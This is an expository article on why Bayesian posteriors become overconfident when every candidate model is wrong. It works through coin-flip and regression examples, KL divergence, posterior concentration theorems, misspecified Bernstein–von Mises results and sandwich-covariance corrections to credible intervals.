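# Overconfident Bayesian posteriors when every candidate model is wrong

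## What does it mean for every model to be wrong?

Bayesian inference starts with a list of hypotheses and a probability for each. Bayes' rule then raises the probabilities of hypotheses that predicted the data well and lowers the others, keeping the total at one. If the truth is missing from the list, nearly all of the probability usually ends up on a single false hypothesis as data accumulate, and someone who takes the result at face value will be almost certain of something untrue.

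This happens in published work. Frank Smets and Raf Wouters compared nine versions of a macroeconomic model, of a kind that central banks use for policy analysis, and one version had a probability of 0.99. Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, resampled blocks of the original time series to make 1,000 alternative data sets and repeated the comparison on each. In 35% of them, some version had a probability above 0.99, and five different versions did so across the data sets. If the original data really justified a probability of 0.99 for one version, resampling them should not so easily produce a probability that high for another.

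### A coin with two candidate models

A coin is enough to show the machinery. Suppose that someone is willing to consider only two possibilities: the coin lands heads with probability 0.4, or with probability 0.6. Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, use this pair to study how Bayesian methods choose between models. Each possibility is a model, meaning a complete assignment of probabilities to the outcomes that might occur, and the two together form the model class. Before the first flip each model has a prior probability, here one half. The likelihood of a model is the probability that it gave to the data that then came in. Bayes' rule combines the two:

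posterior probability of a model = (prior × likelihood) ÷ (sum of prior × likelihood over every model in the class)

If the first flip lands heads, prior times likelihood is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 for the 0.6 model and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 for the 0.4 model. Dividing by their sum, 0.50, gives posterior probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If the next flip lands tails, both probabilities return to 0.5. Each head multiplies the odds on the 0.6 model by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 and each tail divides them by 1.5, so only the surplus of heads over tails matters. Seven heads in ten flips make a surplus of four, which gives odds of 1.5⁴, or about 5.06 to 1, and a posterior probability of about 0.835.

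The forecast for the next flip, called the posterior predictive, is the average of the models' forecasts, weighted by their posterior probabilities. After seven heads in ten flips, it is 0.835 × 0.6 + 0.165 × 0.4, or about 0.567. With these two models, it always stays between 0.4 and 0.6, however the coin lands.

A credible set is a set of values that has a stated posterior probability, commonly 95%. Here the 95% credible set has to include both 0.4 and 0.6 until the probability of one of them exceeds 95%, which takes a surplus of eight (1.5⁸ is about 25.6, a posterior probability of 0.962). The set then contains only that value. As Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes (2025) explain in *The Bayesian Way*, the 95% is a statement about the parameter given the observed data. Coverage is a separate quantity, which measures how often sets built this way would contain the value they aim at if one repeated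 the whole exercise on fresh data.

If the coin really lands heads 60% of the time, the 95% credible set contains 0.6 in more than 99% of runs of 100 flips. If the coin is fair, the set never contains the true head-probability, however many flips there are, because 0.5 was not a candidate. The calculation looks the same in both cases. A posterior probability of 0.835 for the 0.6 model is conditional on the head-probability being one of the two listed values, and people tend to leave out that condition when they report the number.

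### Misspecification and distance from the truth

A model class is misspecified when it does not contain the process that generated the data. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) formally defines a model with an adjustable parameter as correctly specified if some value of the parameter gives exactly the distribution the data came from, and misspecified otherwise. A class containing only the head-probabilities 0.4 and 0.6 is misspecified for a fair coin but correctly specified for a coin with a head-probability of 0.6. Allowing every head-probability between 0 and 1 includes the fair coin, but even that class is misspecified if one flip influences the next. Jewson takes no position on whether the model or the data are at fault in such cases. An outlier may be a recording error or a sign of something the model leaves out.

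Wrong models can be more or less wrong, and the usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a true distribution p and a model q it is

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln( p(x) / q(x) )

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes x. (For continuous data an integral replaces the sum.) Samandar, Martin Barandiaran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Kullback–Leibler divergence*, describe it as the expected value of the log-likelihood ratio: the amount of log-likelihood that the model loses to the truth, on average, per observation. For a fair coin and the 0.6 model the sum has two terms:

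0.5 × ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.4) = −0.0912 + 0.1116 = 0.0204

The divergence is measured in nats because it uses natural logarithms. Over 100 flips the expected loss is about 2 nats, so the true model's likelihood is typically between seven and eight times that of the 0.6 model. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The order of the distributions matters, so the divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. If the coin has a head-probability of 0.6 and the model is a fair coin, the divergence is 0.0201 nats.

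The KL divergence is also the difference in average log loss between the two forecasts, where log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability a forecast gave to what happened. On a fair coin, the correct forecast has an average log loss of 0.6931 per flip and the 0.6 model has one of 0.7136. But each head favours the 0.6 model over the truth by 0.182 nats and each tail favours the truth by 0.223, so a short run with a few extra heads will make the false model look better than the true one.

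The least wrong model is the candidate with the smallest KL divergence from the true process. If the true process is a fair coin, models that give heads a probability of 0.4 and 0.6 tie. Replacing 0.4 with 0.42 breaks the tie, because the 0.42 model's divergence, 0.0130, is smaller than the 0.6 model's. When a parameter indexes the models, statisticians call the least wrong model's parameter value pseudo-true. As Sosa and colleagues explain, the posterior over a finite list of candidates generally concentrates on the least wrong model as data accumulate, whether or not the list includes the truth. When 0.4 and 0.6 tie, no single model is least wrong, yet after a long run of fair flips the posterior nearly always puts almost all its probability on one of the two.

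There is no limit to how bad the least wrong model can be. Suppose again that the coin is fair, but the candidate models now give it a head-probability of 0.1 or 0.2. After 50 heads in 100 flips, and with equal priors, the odds on the 0.2 model are about three trillion to one. Yet a coin that really had a head-probability of 0.2 would produce 50 or more heads in 100 flips less than once in a billion runs. Bayes' rule uses only the ratio of the two likelihoods, which is enormous even though both likelihoods are tiny. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), which discusses automated research systems, warns specifically that a posterior preference for one model over its rivals does not confirm that the model is adequate.

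### M-closed and M-open problems

In their 1994 textbook *Bayesian Theory*, José Bernardo and Adrian Smith call a problem M-closed if the true process is one of the candidate models, although nobody knows which, and M-open if it is not. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, keep a third category, M-complete, for cases in which the analyst could write down the full truth but uses simpler candidates because they are easier to compute or explain. M-open then covers only the cases where nobody can write the truth down. Many recent papers use M-open for both kinds of case. For instance, *Dynamic Bayesian Predictive Stacking via Markovian Spatiotemporal Propagation* (2026) calls a simulation M-open although its designers wrote the true process themselves and then left it out of the candidates.

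Most of the reassuring theorems about Bayesian model comparison assume the M-closed case, in which one of the candidate models is true, but most applications are not M-closed. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) considers M-open the more realistic setting for economic modelling, and *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* calls scientific discovery M-open in general, because the available theories are provisional approximations. As the economics survey also notes, assigning prior probabilities to models is odd in this setting. A model's prior probability is naturally read as the probability that the model is true, so an analyst who knows that every candidate is false ought to give each of them zero.

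The distinction also matters for some proposals to make AI safer. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has proposed a "Scientist AI", which *AI and World Models* (2026) describes as forming theories of the world from evidence without acting on the world. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) sets out to approximate a very expressive Bayesian posterior.

### Wrong priors and wrong likelihoods

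A Bayesian analysis has two inputs, a prior and a model, and errors in them behave differently. Suppose that someone now allows every head-probability between 0 and 1, and starts from a strong, mistaken prior with an expected head-probability of 0.9 and as much confidence as 20 earlier flips would justify. If the prior is a beta distribution, the standard choice, the posterior mean is a weighted average of the prior mean and the observed share of heads, with weights proportional to 20 and the number of flips. If the coin is fair and half of the flips land heads, the effect of the mistaken prior shrinks as flips accumulate, and the posterior mean is 0.70 after 20 flips, 0.536 after 200 and 0.504 after 2,000.

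Suppose the prior is harmless but the likelihood is wrong. Someone records the flips with a device that enters each one twice, and the model treats all the entries as independent. With the two original candidates, a surplus of four heads counts as a surplus of eight, so the 0.6 model passes 95% probability on half the evidence it should need. Another thousand flips do not help, because the device enters those twice as well. Jewson notes more generally that the influence of the prior shrinks as the sample grows, but more data generally cannot repair a misspecified model.

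Both parts of this claim are usually true, but there are exceptions. A hypothesis with a prior of exactly zero keeps a posterior of zero, since Bayes' rule multiplies by the prior, and leaving a hypothesis off the list amounts to giving it a prior of zero. Priors on parameters also keep some influence when one compares whole models, because the likelihood of a model with a free parameter is then averaged over that parameter's prior. Yao and colleagues give the example of a parameter whose estimate lies somewhere between −1 and 1 and whose prior is a bell curve with a scale of 10. Widening the scale to 100 or 1,000 barely changes the estimate, but it divides the posterior probability of the model by roughly 10 or 100. That factor does not shrink as data arrive, although a growing difference in fit can outweigh it.

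Other wrong likelihoods still give sound inferences about the quantity of interest. For example, a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance, fitted to a large sample of moderately skewed data, estimates the mean accurately and with about the right uncertainty.

### Common ways for a model to be wrong

Normal distributions give very low probability to values far from the centre, and real data often contain a few. Suppose a model assumes normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, and the data are 100 readings that average zero plus one reading of 50 caused by a misplaced decimal point. The estimated mean is then about 0.5, five posterior standard deviations from zero, so the posterior all but rules out zero. The cause is the logarithm in the likelihood. Jewson notes that the log loss grows without limit as the probability of an observation approaches zero, so slightly different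 assumptions about the tails of the distribution, or removing one outlier, can lead to very different conclusions.

The device that records each flip twice is an extreme case of ignored dependence. Milder dependence is common, for example among pupils in the same class, successive months of the same economy, or neighbouring positions in a genome. An analysis that treats such observations as independent usually counts the same information more than once.

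The standard regression model assumes equal variance, meaning that the points scatter equally around the line everywhere. The credible interval for the slope is too narrow if the points scatter more at the ends of the range, where they influence the slope most, and too wide if they scatter more in the middle. Oelrich and colleagues also found that comparisons between linear regression models are particularly prone to overconfidence when the models understate the overall variability of the data.

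A missing variable often changes what the parameter means. For example, a regression of lung cancer on coffee drinking might leave out smoking, in a population where smokers drink more coffee. More data would then narrow the posterior around a positive coefficient for coffee. This coefficient is pseudo-true. It may be the best the model can do at predicting cancer from coffee alone, but it is useless for deciding whether to give up coffee. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) argues that the fitting procedure actually targets the pseudo-true value, and that this is dangerous when the scientist wanted something else. *True and Pseudo-True Parameters* (2026) quotes two economists, Hansen and Lee, who for this reason doubt that valid inference about pseudo-true values is of much interest.

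Last, the right hypothesis may not have occurred to anyone. In *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings*, Bhide, Gupta and colleagues (2026) studied a method in which a language model reads a description of a problem and writes candidate statistical models as short programs. They had it write 250 programs for each of three tasks, predicting the yearly losses of American counties from hurricanes, inland floods and wildfires. There is no particular reason to expect the true process to be among these candidates. After data from 20 counties, Bayes' rule gave a single program in each task almost all the weight (1.000 for hurricanes and floods, 0.998 for wildfires).

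Bhide and colleagues then chose the weights differently, mainly by how well the weighted mixture predicted observations left out of the fit. This spread the weight over two or three programs per task, and the program that had previously held all the weight for hurricanes got almost none. The forecasts for ten further counties were about as good as before. This was a small test, but it gave no support for near-certainty in any one program.

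## Why does the posterior become certain of the least wrong model?

The near-certainty about single hurricane and flood programs comes from the way Bayes' rule adds up evidence. Take two models, A and B, and a series of independent observations x₁, x₂ and so on. The posterior odds of A over B are the prior odds multiplied by one likelihood ratio per observation, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

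ln(posterior odds) = ln(prior odds) + ln(A(x₁)/B(x₁)) + ln(A(x₂)/B(x₂)) + …

Here A(x₁) is the probability that model A gave to the first observation. As observations accumulate, the average term approaches its expected value under the true process p. Since ln(A/B) equals ln(p/B) − ln(p/A), and the expected values of those two logarithms are KL divergences, the expected term is

KL(p‖B) − KL(p‖A)

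The log odds drift towards whichever model is closer to the truth, at a rate equal to the difference between the two models' divergences from the truth, so the odds in that model's favour grow exponentially.

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.51 and the candidates are again 0.4 and 0.6. The 0.6 model has a divergence of 0.0166 nats and the 0.4 model 0.0247, so the log odds drift towards 0.6 by 0.0081 nats per flip. After 10,000 flips the expected lead is 81 nats, or odds of about 10³⁵ to one.

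Chance also moves the log odds, by about 0.405 nats times the square root of the number of flips. After 100 flips, the 0.6 model is ahead in only 54% of repetitions. After 10,000 flips, the variation due to chance is about 40 nats, half the expected lead, and the 0.6 model is ahead in about 98% of repetitions. The variation and the expected lead are the same size at around 2,500 flips. At that point, the 0.6 model has a posterior probability above 99% in about 78% of repetitions, and the 0.4 model, which is further from the truth, has a posterior probability above 99% in about 11%.

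The prior odds enter the sum only once. Prior odds of 999 to 1 against the 0.6 model put it 6.9 nats behind, and the drift makes up that deficit in about 850 flips on average.

The drift also doesn't depend on how well either model fits in absolute terms. In the earlier example of a fair coin with candidates 0.1 and 0.2, the log odds of 0.2 over 0.1 grow by an average of 0.288 nats per flip. Candidates 0.169 and 0.5 give the same drift, and the same enormous odds after 50 heads in 100 flips, even though 0.5 is the true value.

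### Two models that are equally wrong

If the coin is fair, the 0.4 and 0.6 models have the same divergence, so the log odds between them have no drift. Each flip moves the log odds up or down by 0.405 with equal probability. They therefore follow a symmetric random walk, whose typical distance from the starting point grows with the square root of the number of flips.

However long the run is, a surplus of twelve heads or twelve tails takes one model past 99%, because each surplus flip multiplies the odds in that model's favour by 1.5, and 1.5¹² is about 130. The typical surplus grows with the length of the run, from about 10 after 100 fair flips to about 100 after 10,000. One of the two models, determined entirely by luck, therefore has a posterior probability above 99% in about 27% of repetitions at 100 flips, 73% at 1,000, 91% at 10,000 and 99% at a million.

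Twelve heads in a row and 5,006 heads in 10,000 flips both contain twelve more heads than tails, so they give the 0.6 model the same posterior probability, 0.992. But for 10,000 flips, the 0.6 model predicts 6,000 heads and the 0.4 model predicts 4,000, each with a standard deviation of 49, so 5,006 is about 20 standard deviations from both predictions.

In a single run that never ends, the walk returns to its starting point infinitely often, so the posterior keeps moving from near-certainty in one model to near-certainty in the other. But the returns become rare. In about half of all runs of 10,000 flips, the odds never return to even during the last 5,000, so the choice of model would look settled to someone watching.

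Autzen (2018), in *Bayesian Convergence and the Fair-Balance Paradox*, argues that the posterior ought to approach one half for each model in such a case. Both models are false, so ideally the evidence would count against both, but their probabilities must add up to one, so the best available outcome is that the evidence favours neither. He also considers a weaker requirement, that the chance of a posterior probability above a threshold such as 0.9 should shrink to zero as the data accumulate.

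Bayes' rule does not meet either demand, even in the milder example that Autzen uses. One of his models contains every head-probability above 0.5, with prior probability spread evenly over them, and the other contains every head-probability below 0.5. Both models come arbitrarily close to the fair coin. Autzen cites a 2007 result by Ziheng Yang that, with a fair coin, the posterior probability of the head-biased model ends up anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal chance. It exceeds 0.9 in one repetition in ten, however many flips there are. The reason is that the posterior for the head-probability narrows around the observed share of heads, while that share typically misses 0.5 by about the posterior's own width. The part of the posterior above 0.5 is then as likely to be 3% as 50%. If the two ranges stopped at 0.6 and 0.4, the edge nearest to 0.5 would dominate each of them and the random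 walk would take over again. (Yang and Zhu have since classified the possible limits.)

Autzen objects to reading the posterior probabilities as a full account of how plausible the models are. He does not dispute the calculation, which is correct given the condition that the head-probability is 0.4 or 0.6. Following Morey and colleagues, he calls a Bayesian who reads the probabilities this way "overconfident" and one who also questions the models and looks at other quantities "humble". In his example, it is enough to look at the posterior for the head-probability, which concentrates around 0.5 and so suggests that neither biased model was a good choice.

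### What the theorems establish

Most model classes contain infinitely many candidates, such as every normal distribution or every smooth curve. It is less obvious that the drift prevails in these classes, because many slightly worse models might together outweigh the best one.

Berk (1966) gave the first general result in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*. Under certain conditions, the posterior probability near the set of pseudo-true parameter values approaches 1. This set can contain several points, and Berk gave an example in which the posterior never settles into a fixed distribution over them. The same happens for the fair coin with candidates 0.4 and 0.6. In *Consistency a Posteriori*, Berk (1970) added conditions under which the posterior converges to a single point, again without assuming that the model is true.

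Bunke and Milhaud (1998), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayes Estimates Under Possibly Incorrect Models*, proved something stronger for models with finitely many parameters. They considered the distance from a parameter value to the nearest pseudo-true value, averaged over the posterior, and showed that it shrinks to zero. This rules out a case that Berk's result allows, in which a tiny posterior probability on very distant values keeps the average far off. They assume, roughly, that:

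- the prior gives some probability to every neighbourhood of every parameter value
- no candidate rules out data that another candidate allows
- the likelihood changes smoothly with the parameter
- candidates far out in the parameter space overlap less and less with the true distribution.

The ordinary normal model meets the conditions on the model if the true distribution has a positive density and a finite variance.

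Bunke and Milhaud also worked through an example in which two parameter values tie for least wrong. Their model is normal with mean θ and a variance that rises with θ², while the true distribution is normal with mean zero and more variance than the model allows at θ = 0. The model can only match the extra variance by moving its mean away from zero, and it does equally well in either direction. If the true variance is 2 and the model's variance is 1 + 2θ², the pseudo-true means are −0.5 and 0.5. In a large sample, the posterior is concentrated near one of them in about half of repetitions and near the other in the rest. Along a single infinite sequence of data, the posterior mean keeps moving over the whole interval between them, including the true mean, zero, which is not one of the least wrong values.

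*Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) extends the theory, under two main conditions, to model classes that a finite number of parameters cannot describe.

The first condition is that the prior gives enough probability to models whose divergence from the truth is close to the smallest available. These models matter because, in a continuous class, the least wrong model is usually a single point with a prior probability of zero. If the posterior is to concentrate within a distance ε of the least wrong model after n observations, their total prior probability must be at least e^(−Lnε²) for some constant L, a bound that can be very small.

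The second condition limits the size of the class. A group of clearly worse models has an exponentially small chance of beating the least wrong model by chance, but with enough groups, some probably would. Kleijn and van der Vaart therefore require that at most about e^(nε²) groups are enough to cover the models at any given distance beyond ε. For models with finitely many parameters, a refined version of the theorem lets ε shrink in proportion to 1/√n, the usual rate when the model is true.

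Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, show that prior probability near the smallest divergence isn't enough to make the posterior concentrate on the least wrong model. In one of their examples, the prior meets this condition but gives no probability to distributions close to the least wrong model in the ordinary sense. In another, the prior does give probability to such distributions, and the posterior still doesn't concentrate on the least wrong model.

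Their positive result concerns convex sets of models, meaning sets that contain every mixture of their members. If every model in such a set is worse than the least wrong model by some fixed margin, the set loses all its posterior probability. In the coin example, an equal mixture of the 0.4 and 0.6 models gives each outcome a probability of 0.5, so two wrong models can forecast better together than either does alone. A set of poor models might keep its probability this way. This cannot happen if the set contains the mixtures and they are also worse by the margin, and the set then falls behind the least wrong model exponentially.

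The models outside a neighbourhood of the least wrong one do not usually form a convex set, so the proof covers them with convex pieces. Ramamoorthi and colleagues require the number of pieces to grow no faster than a power of n, though the pieces can leave out a set of models with exponentially small prior probability. When conditions like these do not hold, the posterior can fail to concentrate near the least wrong model.

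Nobody can check how many least wrong models there are, because that depends on the unknown truth. De Blasi and Walker (2012), in *Bayesian asymptotics with misspecified models*, therefore prove that the posterior gathers around the whole set of least wrong models, whatever its size, as long as there is at least one. They recommend choosing priors that satisfy the stricter conditions for a misspecified class. This need not be much harder, since in two of their examples the conditions for a class that contains the truth were already sufficient. Kleijn and Zhao (2013), in *Criteria for posterior consistency and convergence at a rate*, give a single theorem that covers both kinds of class.

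These results mostly assume that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. They also describe the limit as the number of observations grows, and the posterior can approach that limit slowly when the difference in divergence is small, as with the coin whose probability of heads is 0.51.

### Certainty without a good fit

Kleijn's doctoral thesis, *Bayesian Asymptotics Under Misspecification* (2003), illustrates the theory with data spread evenly between 0 and 2. The model is a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and an unknown mean between −1 and 2, and the least wrong mean is 1. After 400 observations, the posterior mean was 1.005 and the posterior standard deviation was about 0.05.

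The model fits these data badly. A normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 gives a probability of about 32% to values below 0 or above 2, which never occur. The chance that 400 draws from it would all land between 0 and 2 is less than one in 10⁶⁶. This poor fit doesn't widen the posterior, because with a fixed standard deviation, the likelihood ratio between two candidate means depends on the data only through their average. A data set with 200 readings of −99 and 200 readings of 101 would have produced practically the same posterior.

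As data accumulate, Bayesian inference converges on the same model as maximum likelihood, the method that picks the best-fitting parameter value. According to *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (Fortunati, Gini and colleagues, 2017), Peter Huber proved in 1967 that the maximum-likelihood estimate still converges when the model is wrong, and Hirotugu Akaike pointed out five years later that its limit minimises the KL divergence. Bayes' rule also assigns a probability to each candidate.

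The data do contain information about absolute fit. The denominator of Bayes' rule, which is the average likelihood over the whole class, is low when every candidate forecasts badly. But a low value is only informative when compared with the likelihood under a model outside the class, and dividing by the denominator removes this information from the posterior.

In the example with a head-probability of 0.51, the 0.6 model leads the 0.4 model by an expected 81 nats after 10,000 flips. If the true model were on the list, it would lead the 0.6 model by about 166 nats. Both leads grow in proportion to the number of flips, so evidence against the 0.6 model accumulates about twice as fast as evidence for it. But only the 0.6 model's lead over the 0.4 model affects the posterior, because the true model is not on the list. The 0.6 model's expected loss relative to the true model stays at 0.0166 nats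 per flip, but after 100,000 flips its posterior probability is almost always indistinguishable from one.

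## How often do the credible intervals contain the value they aim at?

When a parameter is continuous, the posterior narrows around the pseudo-true value, and its width is supposed to indicate how far off the estimate might be. In Kleijn's example, where the data spread evenly between 0 and 2, the posterior standard deviation of the mean was about 0.05 after 400 observations. The average of 400 observations varies between data sets with a standard deviation of 0.029, so the posterior was wider than it needed to be. Other wrong models produce posteriors that are far too narrow.

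### The Bernstein–von Mises theorem

For a correct model, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem explains why a 95% credible interval usually has about 95% coverage. If the model is smooth, has finitely many parameters and contains the truth, the posterior in a large sample is approximately

Normal( θ̂ , 1/(n·I) )

where θ̂ is the maximum-likelihood estimate, n is the number of observations and I is the Fisher information. The Fisher information has two definitions, which agree when the model is correct. Both use the log-likelihood of a single observation, and the slope of that log-likelihood with respect to the parameter is called the score. One definition of I is the variance of the score at the true parameter value. The other is the average curvature of the log-likelihood there, meaning how sharply it bends downwards. With several parameters, I is a matrix and the variance is its inverse divided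 by n.

Over repeated data sets, θ̂ varies around the true value with the same variance, 1/(n·I). The interval θ̂ ± 1.96 posterior standard deviations therefore contains the true value in about 95% of data sets. The theorem also requires the prior density to be continuous and positive around the true value.

Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, proved a version for wrong models. It involves two matrices:

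- V is the average curvature under the true process. Formally, it is the matrix of second derivatives of the KL divergence at the pseudo-true value θ*.
- J is the average, again under the true process, of the score at θ* multiplied by its own transpose. With one parameter, it is the variance of the score.

The posterior and the estimate then behave differently:

posterior ≈ Normal( θ̂ , V⁻¹/n )

θ̂ over repeated data sets ≈ Normal( θ* , V⁻¹JV⁻¹/n )

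The variance in the second line is called the sandwich covariance because J sits between two copies of V⁻¹. If the model is correct, V and J both equal I and the two variances are the same, but V and J generally differ when the model is wrong. The posterior's width depends only on how quickly the likelihood falls away from its peak, while the spread of the estimates also depends on how much the peak moves from one data set to the next.

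With one parameter, the coverage of a 95% credible interval is the probability that a standard normal variable falls within ±1.96·√(V/J). The sample size cancels out, so collecting more data narrows the interval without correcting its coverage.

The theorem requires a single least wrong value in the interior of the parameter space, and a posterior that concentrates around it at the usual 1/√n rate. It therefore does not apply to the fair coin with candidates 0.4 and 0.6.

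### How large the error can be

Kleijn and van der Vaart illustrate the theorem with a normal model with an unknown mean and a variance fixed at 1. The pseudo-true mean is the true mean, V is 1, and J is the true variance. They point out that coverage can be arbitrarily close to 0 or to 1, depending on the true variance.

Suppose the true standard deviation is 2. After 100 observations, the 95% interval extends 0.196 on either side of the average, but the average varies between data sets with a standard deviation of 0.2. The interval contains the true mean in 67% of data sets. If the true standard deviation is 10, the interval contains the true mean in 16% of data sets.

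If the true standard deviation is 0.5, the average has a standard deviation of only 0.05 and coverage exceeds 99.9%. The interval is twice as wide as it should be, as if three quarters of the data had been discarded. If the model also estimated the standard deviation, coverage would be correct in all of these cases in large samples, because V and J for the mean would then match.

Estimating the standard deviation does not help if the model ignores dependence. Suppose each observation has a correlation of 0.5 with the next one, 0.25 with the one after that, and so on, halving each time. The variance of the average is then about 1 + 2 × (0.5 + 0.25 + …) = 3 times what it would be for independent observations. A model that assumes independence can have the correct distribution for each observation and still produce 95% intervals with 74% coverage. Entering every coin flip twice doubles J relative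 to V, which gives 83% coverage.

Wang, Pati and Bhattacharya (2026), in *Robust Bayesian Inference for Unnormalized Models with Mixed-Domain Data*, give an example with a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped like the normal but has heavier tails. The data have a scale of 4, but the model assumes a scale of 1. A 95% credible interval for the centre has a large-sample coverage of about 56%, and it contained the pseudo-true value in 55% of 500 simulated data sets of 50 observations each. Coverage would be lower, at 38%, for a normal model with a standard deviation four times too small, because distant observations have more influence on its estimate.

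Another simulation by Wang and colleagues is harder to interpret. They generated values on a square grid, each dependent on its neighbours, with vertical dependence twice as strong as horizontal. The model forced the two to be equal. As the grid grew from 20 by 20 to 70 by 70, the coverage of the ordinary 95% interval for the shared coefficient fell from 90% to 18%. A difference between V and J cannot easily explain this, because coverage would then level off as the grid grew. It looks more as if the interval settled about 0.02 away from the target while its width shrank from 0.11 to 0.03.

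### Decisions based on the wrong width

*Risk of Bayesian Inference in Misspecified Models, and the Sandwich Covariance Matrix* (Müller, 2013) compares methods by their risk, which is the average loss that their decisions incur over repeated data sets. It shows that in large samples, decisions about the pseudo-true value generally have lower risk if one replaces the posterior with an artificial one, a normal distribution centred on the maximum-likelihood estimate with the sandwich covariance. This focus on decisions is relevant to Bayesians who might object that repeated data sets don't matter to them because they have only one and want to make a good decision with it.

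For example, suppose a buyer has to order enough material to match an unknown average requirement. Each excess unit costs 1 and each missing unit costs 19, so the order with the lowest expected cost is the 95th percentile of the posterior. If the model assumes a standard deviation of 1, the true value is 2, and there are 100 observations, the buyer orders 0.164 more than the estimate under the ordinary posterior and 0.329 more under the sandwich posterior. Over repeated data sets, the smaller order falls short 21% of the time and costs 0.63 on average, while the larger one falls short 5% of the time and costs 0.41.

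The correction makes little difference in a large sample if the loss is the squared error of a point estimate, because the best choice is then the posterior mean, which is nearly the same under both posteriors. Müller's result also concerns the pseudo-true value, so it does not help someone whose losses depend on a different quantity.

### Ways to correct the width

Müller's artificial posterior is always a normal distribution, even if the sample is small and the likelihood is lopsided. A curvature adjustment keeps more of the likelihood's shape. It replaces the log-likelihood at each value θ with the original log-likelihood at

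θ̂ + C(θ − θ̂)

where the matrix C satisfies CᵀVC = VJ⁻¹V. The peak stays where it was, and the curvature there becomes the inverse of the sandwich covariance. In the example with a true standard deviation of 2, C is one half, so a value 0.2 away from the estimate now loses only as much log-likelihood as a value 0.1 away did before. Giummolè and colleagues use this adjustment for posteriors that replace the log-likelihood with other measures of fit.

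With one parameter, raising the whole likelihood to a power can also correct the posterior's width. With several parameters, the posterior may be too narrow in one direction and too wide in another, and a single power cannot correct both.

Another approach, which Frazier and colleagues have developed, works from the score. The average score in the data is zero at the maximum-likelihood estimate and moves away from zero as θ moves away. Leaving aside a factor that hardly matters in large samples, their posterior replaces the likelihood with

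exp( −(n/2) · s̄(θ)ᵀ J⁻¹ s̄(θ) )

where s̄(θ) is the average score at θ, and J is estimated from the data. Near the estimate, s̄(θ) is approximately −V(θ − θ̂). Substituting this into the formula gives a normal distribution with covariance V⁻¹JV⁻¹/n, which is the sandwich. The correct width therefore comes from the construction itself, without a separate step to stretch the posterior.

Wang and colleagues also start from equations that hold on average at the target value. For each candidate value, they weight the observations as equally as possible while making the weighted data satisfy the equations exactly. Candidates that need very unequal weights get a low posterior probability. In the logistic example, the resulting 95% intervals contained the target value 92% of the time, compared with 55% for intervals from the ordinary posterior. They note that their method can be less precise than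 the ordinary posterior when the model is correct.

*A Bayesian ‘sandwich’ for variance estimation* (2022) describes a 2002 proposal by Kim, which also builds a likelihood from estimating equations and gives the sandwich variance in large samples. These methods still combine the data with a prior, which can help. In a small simulation of a regression with unequal variances, *Bayesian sandwich posteriors for pseudo-true parameters* (2012) found that accurate prior information made the intervals more precise and better calibrated.

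All of these corrections depend on a good estimate of J. The usual estimate averages the squared scores of individual observations, which is right only if the observations are independent. When neighbouring observations have a correlation of 0.5, this estimate misses the dependence and matches V, so the corrected interval is the same as the original and its coverage is still 74%.

### Data in clusters

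Ignoring dependence within clusters, such as schools or regions, can reduce coverage much further. Nobre, Stephens and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian framework for multilevel data under model mis-specification*, simulated 30 to 70 clusters with 200 to 800 members each. Every cluster had its own baseline, and in most scenarios it also had its own slope. When the researchers fitted an ordinary regression that ignored the clusters, its 95% credible intervals contained the average slope between 6% and 15% of the time.

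The estimates were nearly unbiased, but with 30 clusters of 200 members the posterior standard deviation was 0.009 when it should have been around 0.08. Larger clusters made coverage worse, because each extra member narrowed the interval while the real error depended mainly on the number of clusters.

Nobre and colleagues first tried the standard Bayesian bootstrap, which refits the model many times with random weights on the individual observations and treats the spread of the results as a posterior. Coverage was still only 7% to 16%, because this method treats members of the same cluster as independent. Their method also puts random weights on whole clusters, which raised coverage to between 88% and 94%. They applied it to the reading and mathematics scores of 354,340 students in 54 countries. It gave a wider interval for the relationship between the two scores than any of the standard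 multilevel models they tried, including those that let that relationship vary by country.

Simplifying a multilevel model to make it easier to compute can also make it wrong. Koers, Szabó and van der Vaart (2023), in *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models*, studied models in which an unobserved random function undergoes a nonlinear transformation, often a differential equation, and is then measured with noise. Astronomers use such models to estimate quantities like the expansion rate of the universe, and they often replace the exact likelihood with a normal one with the same mean and covariance. Koers and colleagues note that published estimates of this rate have error bars that do not overlap, and they ask whether simplified models are part of the reason.

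They proved that if the parameter determines the mean and covariance uniquely, the least wrong value under the simplified model is the true value, and the posterior concentrates on it at the usual rate. The credible sets can still be too narrow or too wide because V and J can differ. Their theorem allows observations with different distributions. Its conditions are weak enough for these nonlinear models, while those of Kleijn and van der Vaart are too strict.

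### Does anyone want the pseudo-true value?

The statistician David Freedman argued in 2006 that the sandwich estimator is rarely useful. If the model is nearly correct, the usual standard errors are nearly correct too, and if it is seriously wrong, the sandwich gives a good standard error for a parameter that is probably meaningless.

The first half of this argument depends on what "nearly correct" means. A model that ignores dependence can be exactly right about each observation and the quantity of interest, yet its intervals have only 74% coverage. The regressions that ignored clusters had much lower coverage. In these cases, as in the simplified models of Koers and colleagues, the pseudo-true value is the number people want to estimate, and the sandwich covariance is the right correction.

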